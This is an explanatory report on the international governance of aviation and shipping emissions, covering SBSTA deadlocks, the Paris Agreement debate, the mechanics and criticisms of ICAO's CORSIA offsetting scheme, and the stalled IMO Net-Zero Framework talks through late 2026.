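After 1997 SBSTA was still responsible for assigning the emissions, while ICAO and the IMO were to control them. This split gave governments a reason to delay in both places. *Japanese views on decision 2/CP.3, para. 4*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, was written while the two agencies were studying possible controls. It argued against discussing assignment at SBSTA yet, because this could prejudge the agencies' work, and proposed expert meetings to identify the outstanding issues. Faber and Rensma noticed that governments were reluctant to accept responsibility for emissions while no internationally coordinated policy existed to limit them. They added that no forum was properly discussing targets for the two sectors.

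SBSTA turned to the quality of the data. In 2003 and 2004, experts met in Montreal and London to discuss how countries should estimate and report bunker emissions. But when SBSTA discussed these methods in May 2005, the parties could not agree on substantial conclusions. At each of the next five sessions, up to December 2007, they postponed the subject to the next.

SBSTA then agreed, at twenty consecutive sessions from June 2008 to November 2017, to note the information from ICAO and the IMO and invite them to report again. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, observed in 2016 that the convention's bodies typically did little more than this.

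SBSTA could note a report even if the agencies had made no progress. In the reports for July 2001, for example, the IMO said its environment committee had received a study of ships' greenhouse gas emissions in September 2000 but had postponed discussing it because of a heavy workload. In April 2001 the committee had decided to form a working group, which would meet in March 2002. ICAO reported that its experts had decided not to pursue a CO2 standard for aircraft because they thought one would be very difficult to design for such varied operations, and that market pressure already made aircraft very fuel-efficient. The UNFCCC secretariat suggested that SBSTA might wish to take note of the reports.

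SBSTA's four sessions in 2018 and 2019 ended without agreed conclusions on international aviation and shipping fuel. Under the convention's draft rules of procedure, an unfinished item goes on the agenda of the next session, so the subject returned each time. SBSTA deferred it in 2021. In November 2022 staff from ICAO and the IMO came to answer governments' questions, but in 2023 the parties twice failed to reach conclusions. At all four sessions in 2024 and 2025 they agreed only to continue at the next one. At the last of these, in Belém in November 2025, they moved the discussion to June 2026, and ICAO and the IMO then submitted new reports.

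### The Paris Agreement and national pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement does not mention aviation or shipping, though earlier drafts did. According to IISD, one draft would have had governments agree that the two sectors needed global emission reduction targets, and that "all Parties" needed to work through ICAO and the IMO to achieve them. Negotiators deleted this in the second week of the Paris conference. Several months earlier, they had dropped another passage, which encouraged the agencies to develop a levy to help poor countries adapt to climate change.

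The conflict between the two principles probably contributed to the deletion. Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol places the duty on Annex I countries, and the words "all Parties" in the deleted passage would have extended it to every country. Restricting the passage to developed countries would have reopened the argument about competition. The structure of the Paris Agreement also made the sectors easier to leave out, because each country sets its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and no country had been assigned these emissions.

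Lawyers and campaigners have since disagreed about whether the pledges must cover international flights and voyages. Those who think so argue that the Paris Agreement's temperature goal concerns warming from all sources, and that its long-term goal is to balance all human emissions and removals in the second half of the century, with no exemption for transport. They also cite Article 4, which says that developed countries should adopt "economy-wide" targets, and the economy includes airlines and shipping companies. The Paris Agreement also has no equivalent of the Kyoto Protocol's Article 2.2, which handed the two sectors to ICAO and the IMO. IISD warned in 2016 that growth in the two industries under business as usual would by itself put the temperature goal out of reach.

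The opposing argument is that governments decide what their pledges contain, and that the agreement's reporting rules, as the UNFCCC secretariat summarises them, exclude bunker fuel from national totals. A pledge to halve the national total therefore doesn't include bunker emissions unless the government adds them. Supporters of this view can also point out that Article 2.2 remains in force, and that ICAO and the IMO have continued to make rules for their sectors since 2015.

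There is a strong case that pledges may include these emissions, since nothing in the agreement prevents it. The argument that they must include them is weaker, because the agreement uses "should" rather than "shall" when it refers to "economy-wide" targets. A duty to include the emissions would also be hard to apply while governments disagree about whose they are, though a government could use the fuel-sale figure that it already reports as a memo item.

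Two international courts have given advisory opinions on states' climate duties, and neither settled the matter. In May 2024, in response to a request from a group of small island states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them, and complying with the Paris Agreement is not necessarily enough. This duty covers emissions from ships and applies to Liberia and Panama as well as to Greece. For ships, though, the law of the sea refers flag states to the international rules made through the competent organisation, the IMO. The opinion thus strengthens the duty to act on shipping emissions but does not move them into national pledges.

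In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges, which together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court did not decide whether the pledges must cover international transport. Its reasoning still helps the case that they must, because pledges that omit nearly 4% of fossil CO2 can meet the standard only if other sectors cut more or ICAO and the IMO make up the difference. The court also regarded the Kyoto Protocol as still in force, although its last round of targets ended in 2020, so Article 2.2 seems to still bind the countries that remain parties.

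### Expertise, deadlock or a friendlier forum

The simplest explanation is that ICAO and the IMO knew the industries and already regulated them. By 1996 ICAO had limited other pollutants from aircraft engines for fifteen years, and in 1993 its governing council had agreed to cut its limit on nitrogen oxides by 20%, as the UNFCCC secretariat noted in its paper on the assignment options. The IMO was responsible for the main treaty on pollution from ships. Even their critics accepted this argument. Transport & Environment, which thought both agencies had failed, reported in 2009 that environmental groups were still pressing them to act because they were the expert bodies.

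The agencies' expertise doesn't explain why Article 2.2 is so vague, because the climate conference could have set a target for each sector and let the agencies decide how to meet it. Many governments were beginning to press for something like this before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, according to Transport & Environment, but the accord reached there did not mention bunker fuel.

Disagreement over how to assign emissions to countries better explains the form of the article. Governments still had five options in December 1996 and had not agreed on any of them a year later, when they had to finish a treaty built on national targets. Transport & Environment concluded that they bypassed the problem by giving the task to developed countries acting through the agencies, so that no country had to accept a share. The Kyoto compromise supports this, because it sent the unresolved question of assignment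 back to SBSTA. But deadlock cannot be the whole explanation either, because SBSTA was already pointing governments towards the agencies at the session where it narrowed the options, before it had spent much time trying to choose between them.

A less charitable explanation is that governments and industry preferred forums where strict limits were unlikely. Earsom (2022), who studied the EU's efforts in both agencies, writes that each, unlike the climate convention, has an express objective to promote and defend the international sector it oversees. Deese argues that any explanation of the agencies' record on emissions must include their technical focus and the restricted access to their meetings. Governments also had reasons to avoid strict limits. Transport & Environment estimated that bunker fuel produced more than half of Dutch transport emissions. A country that acted alone also risked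 losing business. ICAO's position on fuel taxes was public. Its council had strongly recommended in December 1996 that any environmental levies on air transport be charges rather than taxes, and the tax disappeared from the Kyoto text a year later.

Still, this is mostly evidence of motive. The EU and Switzerland were among those who proposed naming the agencies, and they wanted the option of a fuel tax, so they were unlikely to be looking for a lenient regulator. Oberthür (2003), in *Institutional interaction to address greenhouse gas emissions from international transport*, found that neither agency had yet taken effective action, but that possible competition from the climate regime was an important motive for the work they had done. If so, they took up the subject partly to keep control of it, and they had little reason to hurry because the article set no deadline or fallback.

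The preference for friendlier forums explains more convincingly why the arrangement has lasted than why it was made. In 1997 governments could reasonably expect expert agencies to do better than a deadlocked advisory body. By 2009 they had twelve years of evidence, and Transport & Environment could not find a single binding measure on greenhouse gases from either agency. Governments could have set targets for the sectors themselves at Copenhagen and again in Paris, but did not do so either time.

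## What has ICAO done about aviation emissions?

ICAO's main measure is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in the scheme offset part of the emissions from their international flights by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. ICAO's members agreed to create it in October 2016, almost nineteen years after the Kyoto Protocol directed developed countries to address aviation emissions through the agency. Airlines have until 31 January 2028 to settle their first obligations.

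### From Kyoto to the 2016 resolution

For more than a decade after Kyoto, ICAO studied possible measures without adopting a binding one. ICAO's account of CORSIA's development begins in 2010, when its Assembly, in which all member states vote, adopted goals to improve fuel efficiency by 2% a year and keep net CO2 emissions from international aviation at their 2020 level. The Assembly called these goals "aspirational", so no state had a duty to meet them. It also asked the Council, the 36-state body that governs ICAO between Assemblies, to study a global market-based measure, such as a levy, an emissions trading system or an offsetting scheme.

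In 2013 the Assembly decided to develop such a measure, and a group advising the Council focused on mandatory offsetting. Governments revised a draft at four meetings in 2016 before the Assembly adopted it. ICAO argued that its other measures could not keep up with growth, since it expected traffic to grow by about 5% a year while better aircraft and operations saved only 1–2%. At those rates, emissions would double in about twenty years.

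The Council adopted technical standards in June 2018, and airlines began monitoring their emissions in January 2019. Offsetting was due to start in 2021, but the pandemic cut emissions so much that airlines did not have to offset any for 2021 to 2023, as EDF (2026), an American environmental group, explains.

### Which flights count

The current rules are in ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, which the Assembly adopted in 2025. CORSIA covers a route only if the states at both ends take part in offsetting, and it then covers every airline on that route. The flight from Frankfurt to Chicago counts because Germany and the United States both take part. A flight from Frankfurt to Shanghai doesn't count until China joins in 2027, whether the airline is German or Chinese. A Chinese airline that flew between two participating states would already owe offsets. This approach treats airlines on the same route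 equally and lets poorer countries keep their routes out of the scheme.

ICAO treats each take-off and landing as a separate flight, as the IPCC does, even if two flights share a flight number. It exempts airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year on international flights, aircraft weighing less than 5,700 kg at take-off, and humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. New airlines are exempt for three years or until their annual emissions exceed 0.1% of the 2019 total, whichever comes first.

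### How an airline is assigned to a state

ICAO's *Annex 16 Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023), the binding standard, matches each flight to an airline and each airline to a state. The flight plan usually identifies the airline by its three-letter ICAO code. If the plan gives the aircraft's registration mark instead, the flight belongs to the company whose operating certificate lists that aircraft. If neither the code nor the mark identifies an operator, the flight belongs to the aircraft's owner.

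The airline then answers to the state that requested its ICAO code. An airline without a code answers to the state that issued its operating certificate, and an airline with no code or certificate answers to the state where it is registered as a company. ICAO's *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (2024) lists WestJet under Canada because of its code, Execaire under Canada because of its certificate, and TAG Aviation Asia under China because of its company registration. The UK wrote the same three steps into national law in the *Air Navigation (Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation) Order 2021* (2021).

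This looks like the carrier rule that governments considered in the 1990s, but its consequences are much smaller. The state checks the airline's reports and enforces its obligation, but does not add the emissions to its national total or owe any offsets itself. An airline also gains little by moving to another state, because its routes determine what it owes. The move would only change which government enforces the obligation, and only from the start of the next three-year period. By contrast, a shipowner can avoid a flag-based charge by changing flag.

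States must report emissions even for routes that need no offsetting. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025), 128 states reported their airlines' emissions for 2024, and ICAO estimated the figures for ten others. The total was about 597 million tonnes, around 99% of it from the states' own reports. By contrast, only 45 countries reported aviation emissions to the UNFCCC for 2019.

ICAO also publishes the emissions for each pair of states. Governments therefore now have most of the aviation data they lacked in 1996 for assigning emissions by departure or destination.

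### How much an airline must offset

Each year ICAO compares emissions on covered routes with a baseline. The scheme was designed to hold emissions at their 2020 level, but the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year. The Council therefore used 2019 emissions as the baseline for 2021 to 2023, and in 2022 the Assembly set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions.

The sector's growth factor is the share of the year's emissions that lies above the baseline. For 2024, ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector’s Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) gives 361,159,641 tonnes on routes between the 126 participating states and a baseline of 305,522,071 tonnes:

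(361,159,641 − 305,522,071) ÷ 361,159,641 = 0.15405257

Every airline multiplies its own emissions on covered routes by this number. Suppose an airline emitted 3 million tonnes on international flights in 2024, of which 2 million were on covered routes:

2,000,000 tonnes × 0.15405257 = 308,105 tonnes to offset

The airline does not have to offset the other million tonnes. It can reduce the 308,105 tonnes by using fuels that meet ICAO's sustainability criteria, and must buy credits for the rest. It must offset about 24 of the 158 tonnes emitted by the flight from Frankfurt to Chicago.

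Until 2032 the airline's own growth doesn't affect the calculation. A second airline that also emitted 2 million tonnes on covered routes would have to offset the same 308,105 tonnes, even if its emissions had fallen since 2019 while the first airline's had risen. This favours fast-growing airlines, because established ones must help offset growth they did not cause.

For 2033 to 2035, the sector's growth will determine 85% of the obligation and the airline's own growth 15%. If the growing airline emitted 1.5 million tonnes in 2019, its own baseline is 1.275 million, and it is 725,000 tonnes above it. If the shrinking one emitted 2.3 million, its baseline is 1.955 million, and it is 45,000 tonnes above it. With the 2024 sector factor, their obligations would be:

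Growing airline: 0.85 × 308,105 + 0.15 × 725,000 = 370,639 tonnes

Shrinking airline: 0.85 × 308,105 + 0.15 × 45,000 = 268,639 tonnes

The choice of baseline matters more than this adjustment. The 2024 figures imply that emissions on the covered routes were only 0.5% higher than in 2019. If the baseline had been all of 2019's emissions, airlines would have had to offset 1.7 million tonnes for 2024. Because the baseline is 85% of 2019's emissions, they must offset 55.6 million. Nearly all of that obligation therefore comes from the Assembly's 2022 decision to use the lower baseline.

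When a state joins, ICAO adds its routes to both the current emissions and the baseline. A new member therefore increases the obligation only to the extent that emissions on its routes exceed 85% of their 2019 level.

Airlines submit independently verified reports by 30 April of the following year, and states pass the totals to ICAO by 31 July. ICAO publishes the growth factor by 31 October, and each state tells its airlines how much they must offset by 30 November. Airlines must meet these offsetting requirements every three years. Normec, a certification company, gives the deadline for 2024 to 2026 as 31 January 2028.

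### Credits and double counting

A credit, which ICAO calls an eligible emissions unit, represents one tonne of CO2 that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project might protect a forest or replace smoky cooking stoves. On the advice of a technical body, ICAO's Council approves the programmes that certify projects, rather than examining each project itself. The programmes' registries label the credits that airlines may use. To use a credit, an airline cancels it in the registry so that nobody else can use it. A legal brief by Climate Focus (2026) lists a public record of each cancellation and a verified report to the state among the things states must put into national law.

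A tonne saved could still count twice, once for the airline and once for the country where the project takes place. Suppose a country has pledged to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in a given year. Projects there reduce its emissions from 101 million tonnes to 99 million, and airlines buy the credits for all 2 million. If the country reports 99 million, it meets its pledge with the same cuts that the airlines use to offset their flights.

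To prevent this, the host country must make a "corresponding adjustment" under the Paris Agreement. The country adds the 2 million tonnes back when it compares its emissions with its pledge. Its adjusted figure is 101 million tonnes, so it must cut another million tonnes at home. Before airlines can use the credits, the host government must issue a letter of authorisation committing itself to this adjustment.

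When one country buys emission cuts from another, the buyer subtracts the amount the seller adds. No country makes this subtraction for CORSIA credits, because the airlines' emissions aren't counted in any national total. Avoiding double counting therefore depends entirely on the host country's accounting.

The requirement also means that approving a programme does not guarantee a supply of credits. ACR, an American registry, was one of the first two to receive full approval for 2024 to 2026, but it had not labelled any credits as eligible, according to Fastmarkets' *US withdrawal from Paris Agreement raises questions over CORSIA credit supply*. Most market participants in Fastmarkets' survey expected no eligible credits from American projects, because a country outside the Paris Agreement cannot make the adjustment. American airlines still need credits because they fall under ICAO's rules.

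### Supply and demand in 2026

IATA represents airlines, which have to buy the credits. In a note dated 30 October 2026, reprinted in ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026), it estimated that airlines would have to offset between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes for 2024 to 2026. Only about 43 million eligible credits were available, fewer than airlines need for 2024 alone.

Airlines have an interest in drawing attention to a shortage, because more credits would lower prices. GreenAir News reported that ICAO's forecast of demand was lower, at 100–150 million tonnes, and that the carbon-market firm Abatable estimated 200–220 million. But the official figure for 2024 supports IATA's range better than ICAO's. Three years like 2024 would add up to 167 million tonnes, more than ICAO's upper estimate, and Abatable expects 78 million for 2025.

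The shortage seems to come largely from missing letters of authorisation. A government that signs one can no longer count the credited emissions cuts toward its own pledge, so its reluctance is understandable. In June 2026 IATA launched an alliance to increase supply to 225–250 million credits by spring 2027, according to IATA (2026). By July the alliance's members included the governments of Guyana, Madagascar, the United Kingdom, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and ICAO joined in October.

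The 2025 Assembly had also urged host governments to issue the letters faster. It kept the baseline and the formula, although some governments wanted to reopen them. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) records that China proposed revising the baseline through later reviews and that Pakistan raised the issue of the cost to developing countries. The Assembly reaffirmed CORSIA as the only global market-based measure for international aviation, and ICAO has since used that position to argue against the EU's plan to extend its own carbon market.

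### What changes in 2027

Participation in offsetting is voluntary until the end of 2026. The number of participating states has risen from 88 in 2021 to 126 in 2024 and 130 in 2026. From 2027 a state must take part if its airlines carried more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, or if it was among the states with the most traffic that together carried 90% of the total. Traffic is measured as the weight of passengers and cargo times the distance flown. Least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

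According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026), 134 of 193 member states will take part in 2027. That is only four more than in 2026, but Aslam (2026), in *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*, names China, India and Brazil among the newcomers. A route is covered only if the states at both ends take part, so China's entry adds its routes to all the other participants.

In April 2026 an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) described the scheme as one that "may or may not become mandatory next year". The Council has since approved the list for 2027, but that doesn't guarantee every government on it will make its airlines pay.

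### Criticisms and replies

Critics object most often that CORSIA deals only with growth. The figures for 2024 bear them out:

| Emissions from international flights in 2024 | Million tonnes of CO2 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All flights in ICAO's figures | 597 | 100% |
| Flights between participating states | 361 | 60% |
| Amount that airlines must offset | 56 | 9% |

The share should rise as traffic grows and more states join, but not quickly. After the Assembly changed the baseline in 2022, Transport & Environment calculated that airlines would offset only 22% of international aviation emissions in 2030, according to the aviation news site AirInsight. The group called the change a "watering down". That is fair relative to the original plan to hold emissions at their 2020 level, which turned out to be far below the new baseline of 85% of the 2019 level. But the new baseline is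 stricter than the 2019 baseline that the Council had used during the pandemic.

ICAO replies that it never meant CORSIA to work alone. In the resolution, it prefers better aircraft, operations and fuels, with offsetting to cover what these cannot achieve in time. This describes the design reasonably well, but leaves open whether airlines have enough reason to adopt the preferred measures. Transport & Environment argued that they do not, because offsets are so cheap.

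A rough calculation supports the group. New Kerala's *IATA Launches Alliance to Boost CORSIA Carbon Credit Supply by 2027* (2026) reports that the alliance hopes to raise $4–5 billion from its 225–250 million credits, or about $20 each. At that price, offsetting the flight from Frankfurt to Chicago would cost about $480, or less than $10 per tonne of kerosene. Kerosene costs hundreds of dollars a tonne, so the charge gives an airline little reason to burn less. Airlines consider the low cost an advantage, and the resolution rules out an "inappropriate economic burden" on the industry.

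Offset quality is harder to judge. Transport & Environment said the credits have no environmental benefit. ICAO answers that its criteria, technical advisers and approval of programmes ensure quality, and the 2025 Assembly asked the Council to protect that quality while monitoring supply. The letters of authorisation address double counting, and the shortage of credits suggests that registries are applying the requirement. But the letters are not evidence that a forest would have been cut down without the project. ICAO relies on the programmes to judge that, and they certify projects against an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe that alternative, so some credits may represent emission reductions that would have happened anyway. The shortage also creates pressure to accept more kinds of credit. Pakistan, for example, asked the Assembly to add credits from the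 Paris Agreement's market, which ICAO's advisers plan to assess once it is operating.

CORSIA also leaves out condensation trails and nitrogen oxides, which make aviation's share of warming larger than its share of CO2 emissions. ICAO's members set a goal for CO2 alone and built the scheme to meet it. Airlines generally argue that the other effects are too uncertain to charge for and that research should come first. The effects are uncertain, because a trail's effect depends on the weather and the time of day. But this uncertainty is a better reason to avoid charging each flight a precise amount than to make no allowance at all, since leaving the effects out treats them as zero.

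Enforcement may be the most serious weakness, because ICAO leaves it to each state. A state that cannot apply an ICAO standard must notify the agency of the difference, but it can remain a member. ICAO points to its reporting record and to the training it has organised for 125 states. These are real achievements, but reporting emissions is much cheaper than paying for them, and no airline has yet had to meet a final deadline for cancelling credits.

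The United States matters most here. Carbon Pulse's *US airlines set for huge share of 2024 CORSIA carbon offset demand* (2026) puts American airlines' covered emissions at over 55 million tonnes in 2024, about 15% of the total. That implies an obligation to offset 8.5 million tonnes, but analysts were unsure whether the airlines would take part. The American decision to leave the UNFCCC did not signal a withdrawal from ICAO, according to Carbon Direct's *The United States’ unconventional withdrawal from the UNFCCC*. CleanTechnica (2026) observed in July that the administration, which had opposed the IMO's shipping agreement, seemed to be leaving CORSIA alone.

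If the United States formally left the scheme, no airline would have to offset emissions on routes to or from the country. A German and an American airline flying between Frankfurt and Chicago would still compete on equal terms, since neither would have to offset anything on that route. If the United States stayed on the list without enforcing the rules, the German airline would have to offset its 24 tonnes per flight, while the American one could ignore the obligation. Germany could not enforce that obligation under CORSIA, because the rules leave enforcement to each airline's home state.

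## What has the IMO done about shipping emissions?

The IMO has required new ships to be more fuel-efficient since 2013, and has collected data on the fuel that large ships burn since 2019. It has no binding limit or charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, its members approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which contained both. They postponed adopting it that October, and again on 4 December 2026, when they agreed to negotiate a new text.

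### Efficiency rules, fuel data and strategies

In July 2011, the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted the organization's first binding climate measure, the Energy Efficiency Design Index, by 49 votes to 5. The index divides a new ship's expected CO2 emissions by its carrying capacity and the distance it sails. From 2015, the result for most ship types had to be 10% lower than the average for older ships of the same type and size. The required reduction rose to 20% in 2020 and 30% in 2025. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the five that voted against the measure, and objected to treating developed and developing countries equally.

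A rule for new ships cuts emissions slowly, because large ships last about 25 years. In 2023 the IMO therefore added efficiency rules for existing ships, including a yearly rating from A to E. A ship rated E, or rated D three years in a row, must have a plan to improve, but its owner pays no fine.

IMO data that Gao reports put the average carbon intensity of international shipping in 2025 at 33.1% below its 2008 level. This measure divides emissions by the fleet's capacity and distance sailed, so it can improve while total emissions stay the same. If the fleet offers half as much transport again as in 2008, the whole gain disappears:

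1.5 × (1 − 0.331) = 1.00

The fuel-reporting system dates from 2016, and the first data were for 2019. Every ship above 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) reports its fuel use and distance for the year to its flag state, which checks the report and passes it to the IMO. These yearly totals are enough to charge each ship for its fuel. Governments could assign emissions by route using ICAO's figures for pairs of states, but not using the IMO's totals, which do not show how much fuel a ship burned between any two countries.

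In 2018, the IMO adopted a strategy to cut shipping emissions by at least 50% between 2008 and 2050. It replaced this in 2023 with a strategy that aims for net zero by or around 2050, with emissions at least 20% below the 2008 level by 2030 and at least 70% below it by 2040 (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). The strategy does not bind ships, and support for it may have weakened. In September, the shipowners' association BIMCO (2026) noticed that many delegations avoided mentioning the strategy. The association also doubted that all governments still agreed with its level of ambition.

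### How an IMO rule becomes binding

The IMO makes binding rules for ships by amending treaties. Its rules on air pollution are in Annex VI of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. The annex has 108 parties, and ships registered with them make up 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to IMO (2025).

A proposed amendment must circulate for at least six months before the parties consider it, and adopting it requires two-thirds of those present and voting. Parties then have a set period of at least ten months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' registries hold half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after that period ends, at least 16 months after adoption. It does not bind governments that objected in time.

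The tonnage test could allow a few large registries to block an amendment. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they would need only one or two other large registries to join them.

Flag states and port states share enforcement. The flag state surveys the ship and issues its certificate. Inspectors in the ports of any party to the treaty can check the certificate and detain a ship that breaks the rules, and they may not treat ships from non-parties more favourably. An owner therefore gains little by moving a ship to a registry outside the treaty if the ship still has to call at Rotterdam or Shanghai. The IMO's sulphur limit works this way.

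Countries can enforce shipping rules against foreign ships in their ports, so these rules depend less on any single government than CORSIA does, which leaves enforcement to the airline's home state. If the United States ignored a charge on ships, other countries could enforce it against American ships in their ports, and few large merchant ships fly the American flag.

### The Net-Zero Framework

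The framework would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of the CO2 from international shipping. It would limit a ship's fuel intensity, meaning the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy the ship uses over a year. The calculation covers emissions from producing the fuel as well as from burning it. National inventories count only the burning as bunker emissions, so ammonia made from natural gas would look almost clean in the bunker figures.

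Each year has two targets, a looser "base target" and a stricter "direct compliance target". Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 83 Summary Report* gives the formula, in which Z is the percentage reduction for the year and 93.3 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule is the fleet's average intensity in 2008:

target = (1 − Z/100) × 93.3

| Year | Base target: reduction | Base target: grams per megajoule | Direct compliance target: reduction | Direct compliance target: grams per megajoule |
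|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 89.6 | 17% | 77.4 |
| 2030 | 8% | 85.8 | 21% | 73.7 |
| 2035 | 30% | 65.3 | 43% | 53.2 |

A ship that misses a target can make up the difference with "remedial units", each covering one tonne of CO2-equivalent. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a unit costs $380 for emissions above the base target (a tier 2 deficit) and $100 for emissions between the two targets (a tier 1 deficit). The draft fixes these prices only until 2030.

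A ship that does better than the direct compliance target earns "surplus units". According to Sidley's *The International Maritime Organization Net Zero Framework* (2025), another law firm's summary, the owner can save them for the same ship, sell them to another ship or cancel them, and they expire after two years. The buying ship may belong to a different company, but it can use the units only against a tier 2 deficit, so every ship between the two targets has to pay the $100.

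The payments would go into an IMO Net-Zero Fund. The fund would reward ships that use very clean fuels, pay for research, training and infrastructure in developing countries, and help vulnerable states with the costs of the transition. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) puts the expected revenue at roughly $10–15 billion a year.

The amount due depends on the ship's fuel and not on its flag, owner or route, so none of this requires an assignment rule. The Greek and Liberian sister ships would owe the same amount for the same fuel.

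### One ship's payment for 2028

A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil in 2028, the first year in the original plan, would use about 402 million megajoules of energy, since each tonne holds about 40,200 megajoules. This example assumes a fuel intensity of 93.3 grams per megajoule, the 2008 average.

Tier 2: (93.3 − 89.568) grams × 402 million = 1,500 tonnes, at $380 = $570,100

Tier 1: (89.568 − 77.439) grams × 402 million = 4,876 tonnes, at $100 = $487,586

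Total: $1,057,686

That comes to about $106 per tonne of fuel. The average price of low-sulphur fuel oil was $880 a tonne on 4 December 2026, according to the trade news site Ship & Bunker, so the charge would add about 12%. CORSIA currently adds less than $10 to the price of a tonne of kerosene.

The two prices also affect how much clean fuel is worth buying. Replacing one tonne of oil with the same energy from a fuel with an intensity of 20 grams per megajoule avoids about 2.95 tonnes of emissions. While the ship is above the base target, that saves $1,120 in remedial units, so the owner gains if the clean fuel costs less than $1,120 more than the oil. Replacing about 5% of the oil brings the ship down to the base target. After that, each tonne replaced saves only $295, and many owners would probably stop replacing oil and pay the lower price on their remaining excess emissions.

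If a sister ship ran entirely on the cleaner fuel, it would be 57.4 grams below the direct compliance target and earn about 23,090 surplus units. These units could cover the tier 2 deficits of fifteen ships like the first one. Their owners would pay up to $380 a unit, which might finance the clean ship without money from the fund.

The charge would also rise quickly. If the ship still burned only oil in 2035 and the prices stayed the same, its tier 2 deficit would be 11,252 tonnes and it would owe about $4.8 million, more than half of what the fuel costs today.

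Large ships burn roughly 200 million tonnes of fuel a year. If they all paid as much per tonne of fuel as this ship in 2028, the fund would receive about $21 billion. The lower estimate of $10–15 billion presumably assumes that many owners would cover their tier 2 deficits more cheaply, with cleaner fuel or other ships' surplus units.

### From approval to adjournment

The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by a roll-call vote of 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. The IMO planned to adopt it in October so that it could enter into force in 2027. Approval only allowed the text to circulate, but the same vote would have been enough to adopt it.

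Before the October meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge. At the meeting, Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision. Delegates adjourned the session for a year, according to the UN's account, *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025). The vote was 57 to 49. The 49 who wanted to continue were 46% of those voting, well below the two-thirds needed for adoption. Some governments that voted for delay might have voted for the framework itself, but its supporters could not count on that.

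The two sides still disagreed when the committee met again in April and May 2026. One side wanted to adopt the framework with minimal change, and the other wanted requirements that depended on what the fuel market could supply. Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 Summary Report* (2026) found that a compromise was not possible at that stage.

Talks in September suggested that the framework still had broad support. Observers counted 38 countries that spoke in favour of keeping the carbon price and the revenue mechanism, and 17 against, most of them oil producers. The supporters made up 69% of the speakers, slightly more than two-thirds. But the count leaves out about half of the parties to Annex VI, and a government that speaks for a measure may not be willing to risk sanctions for it.

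A working group in late November ended without an agreed text. According to a University College London readout, summarised in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most states that spoke still wanted the two targets, a central fund and cash rewards for the cleanest fuels. But support had grown for letting shipowners contribute directly to projects instead of the fund, and several delegations argued that Annex VI could not contain mandatory payments.

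### What governments and shipowners want

The United States will not accept a global carbon tax or anything that works like one. It also objects to costs that reach consumers and to any IMO-run fund. It would accept a single fuel-intensity target, with a review by 2035 of whether suitable fuels are available and affordable, and rules that recognise liquefied natural gas, biofuels and nuclear power. According to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), which relies on informal reports from the November talks, the American delegation argued that the IMO exists to administer maritime safety and is not the World Bank. The delegation added that the countermeasures of October 2025 remained available, although it did not want to use them.

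The argument about safety is weak, because the IMO has had a pollution treaty since 1973 and the United States is a party to Annex VI. The objection to a fund is more serious. Collecting and distributing more than $10 billion a year would be new for an agency that mainly sets technical standards, and governments have not agreed who would receive the money.

Saudi Arabia also rejects a mandatory carbon price. Along with Liberia and the United Arab Emirates, it warns that such a price would raise transport costs and hurt remote economies that depend on trade. It has proposed letting shipowners invest in projects that cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. Saudi Arabia and the United States are among the largest oil producers, so they also stand to lose sales if ships switch fuels.

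The Pacific islands, which are among the most remote economies in the world, want a stronger charge. They first asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions and saw the framework as a compromise. They need the revenue to cope with climate change and higher freight costs, and an exemption for their own trade would do nothing about rising seas. Tuvalu has proposed stricter targets than those in the draft. Its minister Simon Kofe said in December that the country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

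The EU wants to keep the mandatory price because it expects a weaker one to discourage investment in clean fuels and make the 2030 and 2040 targets impossible to meet. The EU already charges ships itself, and a global charge would also apply to competing ships on routes outside Europe.

China and Brazil support the framework but want to make it easier to meet. China has asked for more credit for wind propulsion, solar power and shore electricity, which would let shipowners comply without buying scarce fuels. Brazil wants to keep most of the design but relax the first targets. It produces a lot of biofuel and ships iron ore and soya over long distances, so it probably hopes to sell to the new fuel market without paying high charges in the early years.

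Shipowners want a single global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), their main association, argues that companies need certainty before they spend billions on new ships and fuel plants. It also wants the IMO measure to replace regional carbon prices, so owners do not pay twice for the same emissions. The ICS secretary general supports worldwide entry into force by 2029 "if practicable" (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). This position is compatible with either a weak or a strong rule, since both could end the regional charges.

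### The outline of December 2026

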